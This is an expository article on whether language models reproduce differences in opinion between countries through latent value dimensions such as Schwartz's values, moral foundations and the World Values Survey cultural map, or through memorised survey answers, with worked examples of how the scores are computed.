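# Latent value dimensions as explanations of cross-cultural opinion differences in language models

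## The question and the terms it uses

Latent value dimensions are a few underlying quantities that social scientists use to summarise how opinions differ between countries. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can estimate what people in a given country think, and their estimates are often close to survey results. A model may either have learned something like these dimensions and derive a country's answers from them, or have memorised the answer to each question separately.

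Sweden and Nigeria show the difference clearly. The figures below come from King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) and two companion reports, *Parenting priorities* (2023) and *The state of social trust* (2023).

| Share of adults who | Sweden | Nigeria | China | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| call abortion justifiable | 74% | 2% | 5% | 29% | 47% |
| call divorce justifiable | 79% | 5% | 14% | 57% | 63% |
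| pick obedience as especially important in a child | 7% | 58% | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| say most people can be trusted | 63% | 13% | 64% | 45% | 46% |
| pick unselfishness as especially important in a child | 36% | 16% | 29% | 6% | 43% |

A model could get all eight figures for Sweden and Nigeria in the first four rows right by storing them in a national answer table, with one entry for each country and question and nothing linking the entries. Another model could store each country's position on a single scale, with Sweden at +1 and Nigeria at −1, and a midpoint and slope for each question. For abortion, the midpoint is 38% and the slope is 36 points, which gives 38 + 36 = 74% for Sweden and 38 − 36 = 2% for Nigeria. The midpoint and slope are 42 and 37 for divorce, 38 and 25 for trust, and 32.5 and −25.5 for obedience, where the slope is negative because Nigeria's figure is higher. Both models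 give the same eight answers, so asking only these questions about these two countries would not show which model was in use.

A single scale can always fit two countries, because a straight line always fits two points. With more countries, the scale becomes a claim about the world that can be wrong, as China shows. China's answers on abortion and divorce imply positions of about −0.9 and −0.8, close to Nigeria, while its answers on obedience and trust imply a position just past Sweden. No single position fits all four answers, but a position on each of two scales might. The best-known summary of world opinion uses two dimensions. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on one axis from traditional to secular-rational values and another from survival to self-expression values, and asserts that human belief systems "boil down to" these. (Schwartz's basic values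 and the moral foundations are rival summaries with more dimensions.) If that is even roughly true, the 13,200 numbers in a table of 66 countries and 200 questions could be approximated from 732, with two positions for each country and three numbers for each question.

The two models differ when the question is new. Suppose no survey has ever asked whether parents should have a say in their grown children's careers. The table has no entry for this question, but if the model with positions can infer from the wording that it leans the same way as obedience, it can predict more agreement in Nigeria than in Sweden, along with a figure for every other country on its scales.

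Old questions can also distinguish the two models, and here the table fits better. Germany and the UK are level on obedience and one point apart on trust, yet 43% of Britons and 6% of Germans pick unselfishness. A rule that derives answers from positions can hardly put two countries with such similar positions 37 points apart on one question without separating them on many others. A real model could derive most answers and store the exceptions. It could also store a table and answer a new question with the entry for the most similar old one. That would give the right order of Sweden and Nigeria on careers without any dimension, so a correct answer to a single new question is weak evidence that the model uses one.

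### Items, distributions and dimensions

Most of the human data in this field comes from the World Values Survey, an international research programme that has asked national samples about politics, religion, family and morals since 1981. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, surveyed 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories. An eighth began in January 2024 and, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, is planned to run through 2026. The Swedish figures above come from a sister project, the European Values Study, which shares about half of the questions.

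An item is one survey question together with its fixed answer options. The abortion item asks respondents to rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and King's College London counted answers of 8 to 10 as "justifiable". An item's marginal distribution is the share of a population that chose each option. Sweden's 74% is a crude summary of this distribution because it gives only the combined share for answers 8 to 10.

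A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two items rise and fall together. Acceptance of abortion and acceptance of divorce correlate across countries. In the King's data, which cover 24 countries, Sweden and Norway rank highest on both, and five of the six countries lowest on divorce are also among the six lowest on abortion. Correlation across the people within one country is separate from correlation across countries. If half of a population accepts abortion and half accepts divorce, these may be the same half or opposite halves, and the marginal distributions are identical in both cases. The correlation structure is the whole pattern of which items go together, across people or across countries.

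A latent dimension is a quantity that nobody observes directly. Researchers infer it from many answers because it would explain why those answers vary together. In the King's report on trust, for example, analysts ran a factor analysis on a set of related trust items. This statistical procedure summarises many correlated answers with a few quantities. It produced two dimensions, which together accounted for 70% of the variation in the answers. Bridging trust covers people of another religion or nationality and people met for the first time, and bonding trust covers family and neighbours. No respondent was asked about "bridging trust", but the two scores still help distinguish countries. China scores high on bonding and low on bridging, while Brazil and Mexico score low on both.

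An item's loading is how much its answer changes when the latent dimension changes. The slopes in the Swedish and Nigerian example are loadings, with 36 points per unit of the scale for abortion and −25.5 for obedience.

### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can administer a survey item in three ways. They can list the options as A, B, C and D and read off the probabilities of the four letters. They can have the model answer many times and count how often it picks each option. Or they can ask it to write out the percentages, for instance "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 10%, D: 15%", which is called a stated distribution.

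Letter probabilities and stated percentages can favor different answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer World Values Survey items as people of particular countries. On 37% of the items, the option with the highest letter probability was not the one with the highest stated percentage. The letter probabilities were also concentrated on one or two options, far more than human answers are, while the stated distributions were slightly flatter than the human ones. The two methods were about equally accurate when scored only on their top answers, so the advantage of stated distributions lay in their shape.

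Repeated answers also pile up on a few options when they are counted. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared repeated requests for a single travel destination with one request for a distribution. The single picks fell on very few places, while the stated distribution covered 34 or 35. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which is that the variation in one model's repeated answers may have nothing to do with disagreement among millions of people.

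The evidence on accuracy mostly favours stated distributions. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys with eight methods, and stated distributions consistently came closest to the spread of opinion within groups. Making the model pick a single option worked best for predicting an individual's answer. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were also more accurate with stated distributions than with sampled answers, but models trained to imitate human behaviour tended to show the reverse. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's stated distributions for American groups were closer to the truth than people's guesses, with an average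 distance of 0.204 against 0.250, where 0 is a perfect match. That is a modest standard, because people are poor at guessing what the other political party thinks.

Asking a model what percentage of people in a named country chose each answer to a well-known survey question is very close to asking it to look up the figures in a table of national answers. The method with the best scores may also be the one most likely to prompt recall, which is a problem for anyone studying whether the model uses value dimensions.

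The wording around the item can also affect the answers. Country prompting means telling a model either to answer as people of a named country or to predict their answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four commercial and open models 101 items and measured how much closer each wording brought the answers to the survey's, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.031 closer when it played a person from the country, 0.073 closer when it predicted such a person's answer, and 0.007 closer when the prompt only mentioned that the user came from there. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but the wording made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

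### GlobalOpinionQA and the matching of frequencies

The practice of judging models by how well they match opinion frequencies owes much to GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It contains 2,556 items, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each item, Durmus and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave the options with the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. They scored similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and averaged the scores over all items. They asked each item as written, then asked how someone from a given country would answer it, and then asked it in translation. Answers to the items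 as written most resembled opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Naming a country moved the answers towards opinion in that country, but translating the items did not have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues still use the dataset, taking the 100 items on which countries disagree most.

Durmus and colleagues were wary of the country result and suggested that the model might have learned superficial associations between countries and values. When asked to answer as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, their model gave a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", compared with about 31% and 42% in the Russian survey. Such an error would result from a crude rule that makes every answer about Russia more conservative, but not from a correct table of survey answers.

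When a score averages over items one at a time, a model can also do well by giving noncommittal answers. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and territories by their similarity to the opinions OLMo-3.1-32B stated when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model's training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolian respondents spread their answers almost evenly over the options, so a noncommittal distribution fits them well.

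In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) call matching separate items "a low bar". They point out that a model can get the level of support for each of two policies right but miss that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. They also found that a small model fine-tuned on text from particular groups matched those groups' marginal distributions better than the same model did with role-play prompts, but matched the correlations between items worse.

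Whether this distinction matters depends on what the model is used for. A good table of survey results is enough for someone who wants the Nigerian figure on divorce, and it will often be more accurate than a general rule. But researchers also use models to try out a survey before paying for it, and developers want systems that can represent many populations on questions pollsters haven't thought of. A table doesn't help with these uses because it covers only questions that people have already answered. A model needs to capture some of the reasons Swedes and Nigerians disagree now to predict where they will disagree next, and matching known answer frequencies is weak evidence that it does.

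### Three separate claims

A language model's accuracy in reproducing differences in opinion between countries does not show that it uses value dimensions to do so. The question involves at least three claims, and each can be true while another is false.

**The model reproduces country positions.** This means that a country's position on a set of dimensions, computed from the model's answers to the items that define them, is close to its surveyed position. Daryani and colleagues tested this with ten items and the cultural map. Four recent models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, with a lag of several years. A table of each country's answers to those ten items would pass the same test equally well.

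**The model's answers have the right structure.** This means that items that rise and fall together among humans also do so in the model's answers. A model can place countries correctly without this structure, because their positions depend on only ten items from a long questionnaire, and its answers to the rest may not follow the human pattern. Shifting every country's answers by the same amount in the liberal direction would leave the correlations across countries unchanged but put every country in the wrong place.

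**The model uses the dimensions to produce its answers.** This claim concerns how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, and neither of the other two claims implies it. A model that only copied from a perfect table of national answers would reproduce every country's position and the correlations across countries, because the human answers contain both. A model might also rely on the dimensions but badly misplace Nigeria on them, and so get Nigerian answers systematically wrong. To support the claim, an experiment has to distinguish using the dimensions from recalling memorized answers, for instance by using unfamiliar survey items, withholding the country's name, or altering the model's internal state and seeing which answers change.

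## How Schwartz values, moral foundations and the cultural map are computed

Testing whether a model uses value dimensions requires choosing particular dimensions, and the three best-known sets come from quite different procedures. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz listed human goals first and then wrote questions to measure them. Moral Foundations Theory also began with a list, in this case of moral concerns, which has since been revised. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his collaborators applied factor analysis to answers to existing survey questions to find the dimensions behind them.

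### Schwartz's ten values, and the later nineteen

For Schwartz, a value is a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Obedience counts as a value because it can matter at work, at school and in the family, whereas an opinion about abortion concerns only one kind of act. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a 2003 text reissued by the European Social Survey, Schwartz (2023) derives ten values from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with each other, and what groups need to survive. He derives conformity, for example, from the fact that groups fall apart unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

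| Value | Goal | Narrower values in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Unchanged |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
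| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Unchanged |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to one | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Tolerance; concern; nature |

The right-hand column lists seventeen values, and face (protecting one's public image) and humility bring the total to nineteen. Schwartz treats values as a continuum that researchers may divide wherever it suits them, so the longer list is compatible with the shorter one. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) compare this to a colour circle, which has no natural border between red and orange.

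Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing from Schwartz's questionnaire, and his team assigned each one in advance to one of the ten values. The added items correlated with the other items for those values as expected. This is some evidence that the list of ten values is complete, although it depends on the local researchers having thought of whatever was missing.

### From portraits to centred scores

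Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract words such as "equality" and "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives. People with little schooling found this hard. The later Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes a person, for example someone who thinks it important to be rich and wants expensive things, and asks "How much like you is this person?" Respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because Schwartz expected that thinking about themselves first would bring to mind many traits unrelated to values.

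The portrait questionnaire comes in several lengths. The European Social Survey used 21 portraits in its first eleven rounds, with three for universalism and two for each other value. A 57-item version has three portraits for each of the nineteen values. The short version is less reliable. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports an average internal reliability for the ten values of 0.57 with 21 items and 0.77 with 57, where 1 means a value's items agree perfectly.

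A new version with 20 items replaced the old one in the survey's twelfth round (2025–26). Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* that each portrait is now a single gender-neutral sentence and that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. For example, the conformity portrait used to describe someone who believes people should do what they're told, and it now describes someone who never wants to violate rules or regulations. The change also matters for language models, because their training data includes far more published results for the old portraits than for the new ones.

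To score the answers, the researcher first reverses the codes so that 6 means "very much like me", then averages the items for each value, and finally subtracts the person's own average over all the items. This last step is called centring.

Suppose Ana and Ben both average 5 on the two benevolence portraits, but Ana averages 5 on the whole questionnaire and Ben averages 3.5. Subtracting each person's overall average gives centred benevolence scores of 0 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben. Benevolence is therefore about average in importance among Ana's values, but one of the most important for Ben.

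Schwartz gives two reasons for this step. People differ in how they use a rating scale, and some call nearly every portrait similar to themselves. Values are also supposed to affect behaviour through trade-offs, so how much a person cares about success relative to helping others matters more than the absolute rating of either. Differences in scale use also affect comparisons between countries. In figures that GESIS published from the survey's 2012 round, Germans averaged 4.86 on the two self-direction portraits, against 4.63 across all 29 countries. That gap would mean little if Germans had rated everything higher, but they rated being rich lower, at 2.70 against 3.10.

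Centring itself produces negative correlations between values. If each of the ten values has the same number of items, a person's ten centred scores must add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces others down. If the scores also have equal variance, the average correlation between two values must be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if the answers are random. A researcher who finds that opposing values correlate negatively in a language model's centred answers therefore has to show that the correlations are stronger than this and follow the pattern Schwartz's theory predicts.

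For this reason among others, researchers don't always centre scores. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people or groups and for relating values to other variables, but raw scores for factor analysis and other studies of how the values relate to one another. Some researchers object to centring more generally. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* reports its tests with both kinds of score. Borg and Bardi discuss unfolding, which places people and values in the same space, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. Unfolding doesn't assume that the values form a circle, so the results can show a different arrangement.

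### The circle and its two contrasts

In Schwartz's theory, the values have a fixed order around a circle. Starting from self-direction, the order is universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, which is next to self-direction. (Conformity and tradition share a wedge, with tradition on the outside.) Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. For example, someone who seeks success usually gains status too. Opposite values conflict, as when the pursuit of novelty undermines inherited customs. The theory doesn't specify the distances between values, so the equal spacing in most drawings is only a convenience.

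Two contrasts summarise the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement, and researchers differ on whether to include it in the openness score. A researcher can score a person on the first contrast by subtracting the average of their conservation values from the average of their openness values. Centring does not change this difference, because it subtracts the same amount from both averages.

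Researchers usually check the order with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a flat map so that more strongly correlated items lie closer together. They then look at whether the self-direction items form one region, the universalism items the next, and so on around the circle.

Correlations in the raw German answers from 2012 roughly follow this pattern. After a correction for measurement error, power correlates at 0.98 with its neighbour achievement, at 0.51 with stimulation further round, at 0.34 with self-direction and at −0.20 with universalism on the opposite side. However, hedonism, which lies between achievement and stimulation, correlates with power at only 0.41, and the lowest correlation is with tradition, at −0.26. Many of the other correlations in the German data are positive even between fairly distant values, partly because some people say most of the portraits are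 like them. The circle requires correlations to fall as the distance between values grows, so opposite values need not correlate negatively in raw answers.

Researchers can also use the circle to predict roughly how all ten values relate to an attitude outside the questionnaire, once they know which value is most positively related to it. The correlation should fall in both directions around the circle and be lowest on the far side. Religiosity, for instance, usually has its highest correlation with tradition and its lowest with hedonism. Readiness to adopt new practices such as using the internet, which was still new when Schwartz wrote the proposal, rises with stimulation, hedonism and self-direction and falls with conformity, tradition and security. When an attitude doesn't fit the pattern, Schwartz takes this as a sign that several kinds of motivation affect it.

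### Schwartz's separate orientations for countries

Schwartz's ten values describe individuals. He devised a separate set of seven orientations for countries, because values that correlate among people within a country may not correlate across country averages. Embeddedness (preserving the group and its traditions) is opposed to intellectual autonomy (freedom to pursue one's own ideas) and affective autonomy (freedom to pursue one's own pleasures). Hierarchy is opposed to egalitarianism, and mastery (trying to change the world) is opposed to harmony with the world.

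Schwartz needed a second set of dimensions for comparing countries because values can group differently across countries than across individuals. At the individual level, authority belongs to power and humility to tradition, and people who want authority over others tend not to value humility. At the country level, both belong to hierarchy. A society that accepts unequal roles can value authority in those at the top and humility in those below, so its averages on both can be high.

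Researchers compute these scores by correcting responses for scale use, averaging each item over a country's respondents, and then averaging the items that belong to each orientation. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) note that researchers have used the results to study topics such as corporate governance and democratisation. A country's average on the ten personal values is a different measure. It is a valid summary of the country's people, but country averages may not form the circle, so a language model whose country estimates don't form one isn't necessarily wrong.

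### Moral foundations: from five to six

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues have developed since 2004, is narrower than Schwartz's theory because it covers what people judge to be right and wrong and leaves out goals such as excitement or success. According to the theory, people are born prepared to learn a few kinds of moral concern, and cultures build different moralities on them. The original five foundations were care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers disgust and the sense that some things are sacred.

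The first widely used questionnaire had six scored items for each moral foundation. Respondents rated how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, was to their moral judgments on three of the items, and how much they agreed with a moral statement on the other three. Answers ran from 0 to 5, and a foundation's score was the average of its six items.

Fairness was a problem because the word covers two ideas that often conflict. Some people think it fair for everyone to receive the same, and others think it fair for those who contribute more to receive more. A population devoted to equal shares and a population devoted to rewarding merit could get the same fairness score. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, split the foundation into equality and proportionality and kept the other four. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised,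 rich and democratic, which describes the societies that most psychology samples come from.)

The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the MFQ-2, drew on data from 25 populations. It has 36 statements, six for each foundation. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). For example, one equality statement favours everyone making the same amount of money, while one proportionality statement favours more money for people who work harder. A person's score on a foundation is the mean of the six ratings, so someone who answers 5, 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 on the care statements has a care score of 25/6, or about 4.2. A country's profile is the six foundation scores, each averaged over its respondents.

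Standard MFQ-2 scores, unlike Schwartz's, are not centred on each person's own mean. If one person scores 4.5 on all six foundations and another scores 3 on all six, centring would give both of them zeros throughout, but on the usual reading of the MFQ-2 the first person has stronger moral concerns of every kind. Moral foundations researchers need the absolute levels because one of their best-known claims is that American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five original foundations more evenly. However, without centring, a habit of agreeing with statements can raise all six scores together for a person, a country or a language model.

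Moral foundations theory predicts much less than Schwartz's theory about how its parts relate to each other. Its foundations are an unordered list. Researchers often group care and fairness as "individualising" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. This grouping describes correlations found mostly in Western samples. The theory does not imply that someone who cares more about suffering must care less about authority, and a person may score high on both equality and proportionality despite the tension between them. Atari and colleagues found that the relations between foundations, and between foundations and other traits, varied across populations.

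A researcher can compare a model's Schwartz scores with both a theoretical pattern and human data. Moral foundation scores can only be compared with human data, separately for each population. Haidt and colleagues have also never claimed that five or six foundations is the final number, and they have considered others, such as liberty. Keeping the list open let them correct the fairness scale, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a moral concern that fits none of the foundations can be added as a new one.

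### The ten indicators behind the cultural map

The cultural map is computed from survey answers. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker ran a factor analysis on ten indicators from World Values Survey data on 65 societies. The analysis produced two dimensions, and they named each one according to the items that loaded on it.

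Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, lists the indicators with loadings from the World Values Survey's documentation:

| Traditional to secular-rational | Loading | Survival to self-expression | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.70 | National priorities: security or self-expression | 0.59 |
| Obedience and faith over independence and determination in children | 0.61 | Happiness | 0.59 |
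| Whether abortion is justifiable | 0.61 | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 0.58 |
| National pride | 0.60 | Signing a petition | 0.54 |
| More respect for authority | 0.51 | Trust in most people | 0.44 |

The sign of each loading depends on which end of the axis counts as high. The published map places secular-rational countries at the top, so a stronger belief that God is important moves a country down. These loadings are for individual respondents. Inglehart and Baker found higher loadings across country averages, such as 0.91 for the importance of God, because averaging removes much of the variation between people in the same country.

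Two of the indicators combine several answers. The autonomy index is based on whether respondents choose independence and determination, or obedience and religious faith, as qualities that children should learn. For the post-materialist index, respondents pick the two most important goals for their country from a list of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. The last two count as post-materialist.

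Schwartz objects to inferring values from questions of this kind because the answers depend on current events. When other researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. The jobs option produces more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices option does when inflation is high. Schwartz also compared the four goals with his ten values in eleven samples from seven countries. In every sample, people who chose order tended to value conformity and security. But choosing to fight rising prices was associated with conservation values in about a third of the samples and with power and achievement in another third. In Israel, giving people more say appealed most to people with conservative values, possibly because they felt that the government at the time was ignoring them.

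This is a fair criticism of one indicator. The map has nine others, though some, such as happiness and trust, can also change with events. The designers made this choice because they needed questions that many countries had answered in many years. Johnson notes that the importance of religion in a person's life is closely related to the first axis, but the map leaves it out to keep the set of questions stable over time.

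The meaning of the axes is also less certain than their names suggest. The World Values Survey describes the second axis as people's autonomy from kinship obligations when they plan their lives, but none of the axis's five indicators is about relatives. A factor analysis can show that happiness, trust and petition-signing correlate across societies, but people have to decide what to call the factor they share.

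### From country averages to coordinates

Studies of language models usually follow a procedure that Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) applied to 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, describe it as follows for the 88 countries with complete data.

They start with each country's average answer to the ten indicators. They standardise each average by subtracting the mean of all the countries and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries are spread. A standardised value of +1 means that a country lies one standard deviation above the mean. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, then finds the weighted sums of the ten standardised values that capture the most variation between countries. The first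 two sums are PC1 and PC2, and a final step converts them to the units of the published map:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

On the cultural map, x runs from survival to self-expression values and y from traditional to secular-rational values. To place a language model on the map, researchers treat its answers as those of an additional country and compute its position with the means, standard deviations and weights from the real countries.

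The analysis doesn't determine which component corresponds to which axis or which end is positive, so the researcher has to check both before applying the formulas. Inglehart and Baker also rotated their factors, turning the two axes together until each indicator loaded mainly on one of them. Unrotated components can point in somewhat different directions. Dropping countries also changes the means and the weights. Because the formulas multiply PC1 by 1.81 and PC2 by 1.61, a one-unit gap in PC1 adds about 12% more distance on the map than the same gap in PC2.

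Daryani and colleagues scored each axis as the plain average of its standardised components, without estimating weights. They counted the four child qualities as separate variables, which turns the ten indicators into thirteen components. This rule is easy to apply to both survey respondents and models. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it can give one topic a large share of the score. If the four child qualities all belong to the traditional axis, as they do in Inglehart and Baker's index, they make up four of its eight components and carry half the weight in a country's score on that axis.

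Daryani and colleagues also standardised differently, dividing by the spread among individual respondents. This is much larger than the spread among country averages because people within a country disagree so much.

A small example for Sweden uses only two items from the traditional axis, abortion and obedience, and only the King's College London figures for Sweden, Nigeria, China, Germany and the UK. Nigeria is included for comparison. On average across the five countries, 31.4% of adults call abortion justifiable and 19% pick obedience.

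| Step | Sweden | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Call abortion justifiable | 74% | 2% |
| Pick obedience | 7% | 58% |
| **Replication method** | | |
| Abortion, relative to the spread of countries | +1.58 | −1.09 |
| Obedience, same, with the sign reversed | +0.61 | −1.98 |
| Component score | +1.25 | −1.76 |
| Map coordinate y | +2.0 | −2.8 |
| **Equal-weight method** | | |
| Abortion, relative to the spread of respondents | +0.92 | −0.63 |
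| Obedience, same, with the sign reversed | +0.31 | −0.99 |
| Average | +0.61 | −0.81 |

In the replication method, Sweden's abortion figure is 42.6 points above the mean, and the standard deviation across the five countries is 26.9 points, so its standardized score is 42.6/26.9 = 1.58. Obedience counts in the traditional direction, so we reverse the sign of its score, which gives 0.61. With only two items, principal component analysis weights them equally. Adding the two scores and dividing by √(2 + 2r) = 1.75, where r = 0.53 is the correlation between the items, gives 1.25. The division gives the component a standard deviation of 1 across the countries. The formula for y then gives 1.61 × 1.25 − 0.01, or about 2.0.

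The equal-weight method divides the same 42.6 points by 46.4, the standard deviation among individuals when 31.4% say yes and the rest say no. Averaging the two items gives Sweden 0.61. This method puts Sweden and Nigeria 1.4 units apart, compared with 4.8 under the replication method, using the same answers. These are not the countries' true coordinates, because the real map uses all ten indicators, but published results also differ in scale. The average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map in Daryani and colleagues' data, while Tao and colleagues report distances of more than 4 between some countries and a model. An error of 0.4 would be small in Tao and colleagues' study but as large as the average country's distance from the centre in Daryani and colleagues' data.

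### What each system predicts about a new question

| | Schwartz values | Moral foundations | Cultural map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Theory of human goals | Theory of moral concerns, revised in the light of data | Existing survey answers |
| Describes | People, with a separate set for countries | People | Mainly countries |
| Arrangement | Circle | List | Two axes |
| Score | Average of a value's items, minus the person's overall average | Average of six items | Weighted sum, or plain average, of standardised answers |

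Whether one system can substitute for another is an empirical question, which Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012) asked about Schwartz's values and Inglehart's measures in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*. The systems clearly overlap. Schwartz's tradition value, the authority foundation and the traditional end of the cultural map all relate to obedience, and a country high on one will often be high on the others. The systems differ more in what one can predict from them about a new question, such as the earlier one about whether parents should have a say in their grown children's careers.

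Applying Schwartz's theory starts with deciding which goals the question involves. Agreement seems to express conformity and tradition, since honouring one's parents is among the items that define conformity. It conflicts with self-direction, which includes choosing one's own goals. The positions of the other values on Schwartz's circle then predict how agreement varies. It should be fairly high among people who value security, lower among those who value benevolence or power, and lowest among those who value self-direction and stimulation. A single survey could disprove most of the ten predictions that follow from this one judgment about the wording.

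Moral Foundations Theory makes fewer predictions here. The question plausibly involves authority, so people with high authority scores should agree more. The theory makes no prediction about people who score high on care or equality, so a researcher would have to derive one from correlations in earlier data. Even the authority prediction is doubtful if respondents see a career as a practical matter rather than a moral one.

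To predict a country's average answer to the new question from the cultural map, we need the question's loading on each axis. The safest way to get the loadings is to ask the question in several countries and estimate them, but then the question is no longer new. Otherwise someone has to guess them from the wording. The question resembles the item on obedience in children, which belongs to the traditional axis, but it is also about autonomy from one's family, which the World Values Survey gives as the meaning of the self-expression axis. The choice of axis hardly matters for comparing Sweden and Nigeria, because Sweden is higher on both. It matters for China, which the map places high on secular-rational values but well below Sweden on self-expression. Placing the question on the traditional axis predicts that few Chinese respondents would want parents to have a say, in line with the 6% who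 pick obedience, while placing it on the self-expression axis predicts that considerably more would.

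## How much the dimensions explain among human populations

Predictions like these can succeed only as far as countries' positions are related to people's answers. If the two map axes account for half of the variation between countries on some question, a language model that relies on the axes alone can account for no more than half. This limit is much higher for predicting country averages than for predicting individuals' answers. A model that did much better than the limit would need other information, such as remembered survey results.

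### Country averages

In Inglehart and Baker's data on 65 societies, the two dimensions accounted for about 70% of the variation between countries in the ten indicators. If the ten indicators were unrelated, two dimensions would account for 20%, or somewhat more by chance in a sample of 65. But factor analysis fits the dimensions to those ten indicators, so they will usually explain less of the variation in other questions.

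Inglehart analysed data from 1990–1991 on more than twenty variables, covering subjects from politics to economic life and sexual behaviour. Two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries, according to *Exploring the Unknown*, which forecast countries' map positions before the survey's 2005–2006 wave. The same two dimensions appeared in data from 1995–1998, which included 23 more countries. This makes it less likely that they were an accident of the first sample, although many countries were in both samples.

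All of these results come from one survey programme, so a harder test is to look for the pattern in data that other researchers collected with other questionnaires. Fog (2021), in *A Test of the Reproducibility of the Clustering of Cultural Variables*, compared independent sets of published country scores and found the same two factors in each. The first combines economic development and modernisation with traits such as collectivism and conservatism. The second separates East Asian countries from the rest, and Fog suspects that it partly reflects how people use rating scales. Further factors did not reproduce across the sets. In a larger collection of 92 variables from 33 studies and 125 countries, the first factor accounts for 34% of the variation and the second for 15%, again about half in total.

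Fog's factors don't line up with the axes of the cultural map, but this matters less than it seems, because rotating both axes together doesn't change the distances between countries. For example, a rotation of 45 degrees changes a country's coordinates from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0). Fog argues that many published dimensions with different names are the same two factors rotated by different amounts, and Kaasa and Minkov (2022), in *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?*, reached a similar result with answers from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. A language model could therefore have learned the right two-dimensional space without any internal quantity that corresponds to "self-expression".

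It is also unclear whether there are two dimensions. Inglehart reported in 2018 that a single factor accounted for 81% of the variation between countries in the most important cultural dimensions. Different systems of value dimensions also overlap heavily at the country level. The supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism* compare Schwartz's country scores for autonomy versus embeddedness with an index of individualism built from World Values Survey items. Across 37 countries, the two correlate at 0.92, so they share about 85% of their variation. Country averages alone will therefore rarely show whether a language model has learned Schwartz's dimensions or Inglehart's.

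### People within countries

Most disagreement in the world is between people in the same country. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the total variation that lies between countries. It would be 0% if every country had the same average answer, and 100% if everyone within each country gave the same answer but countries differed.

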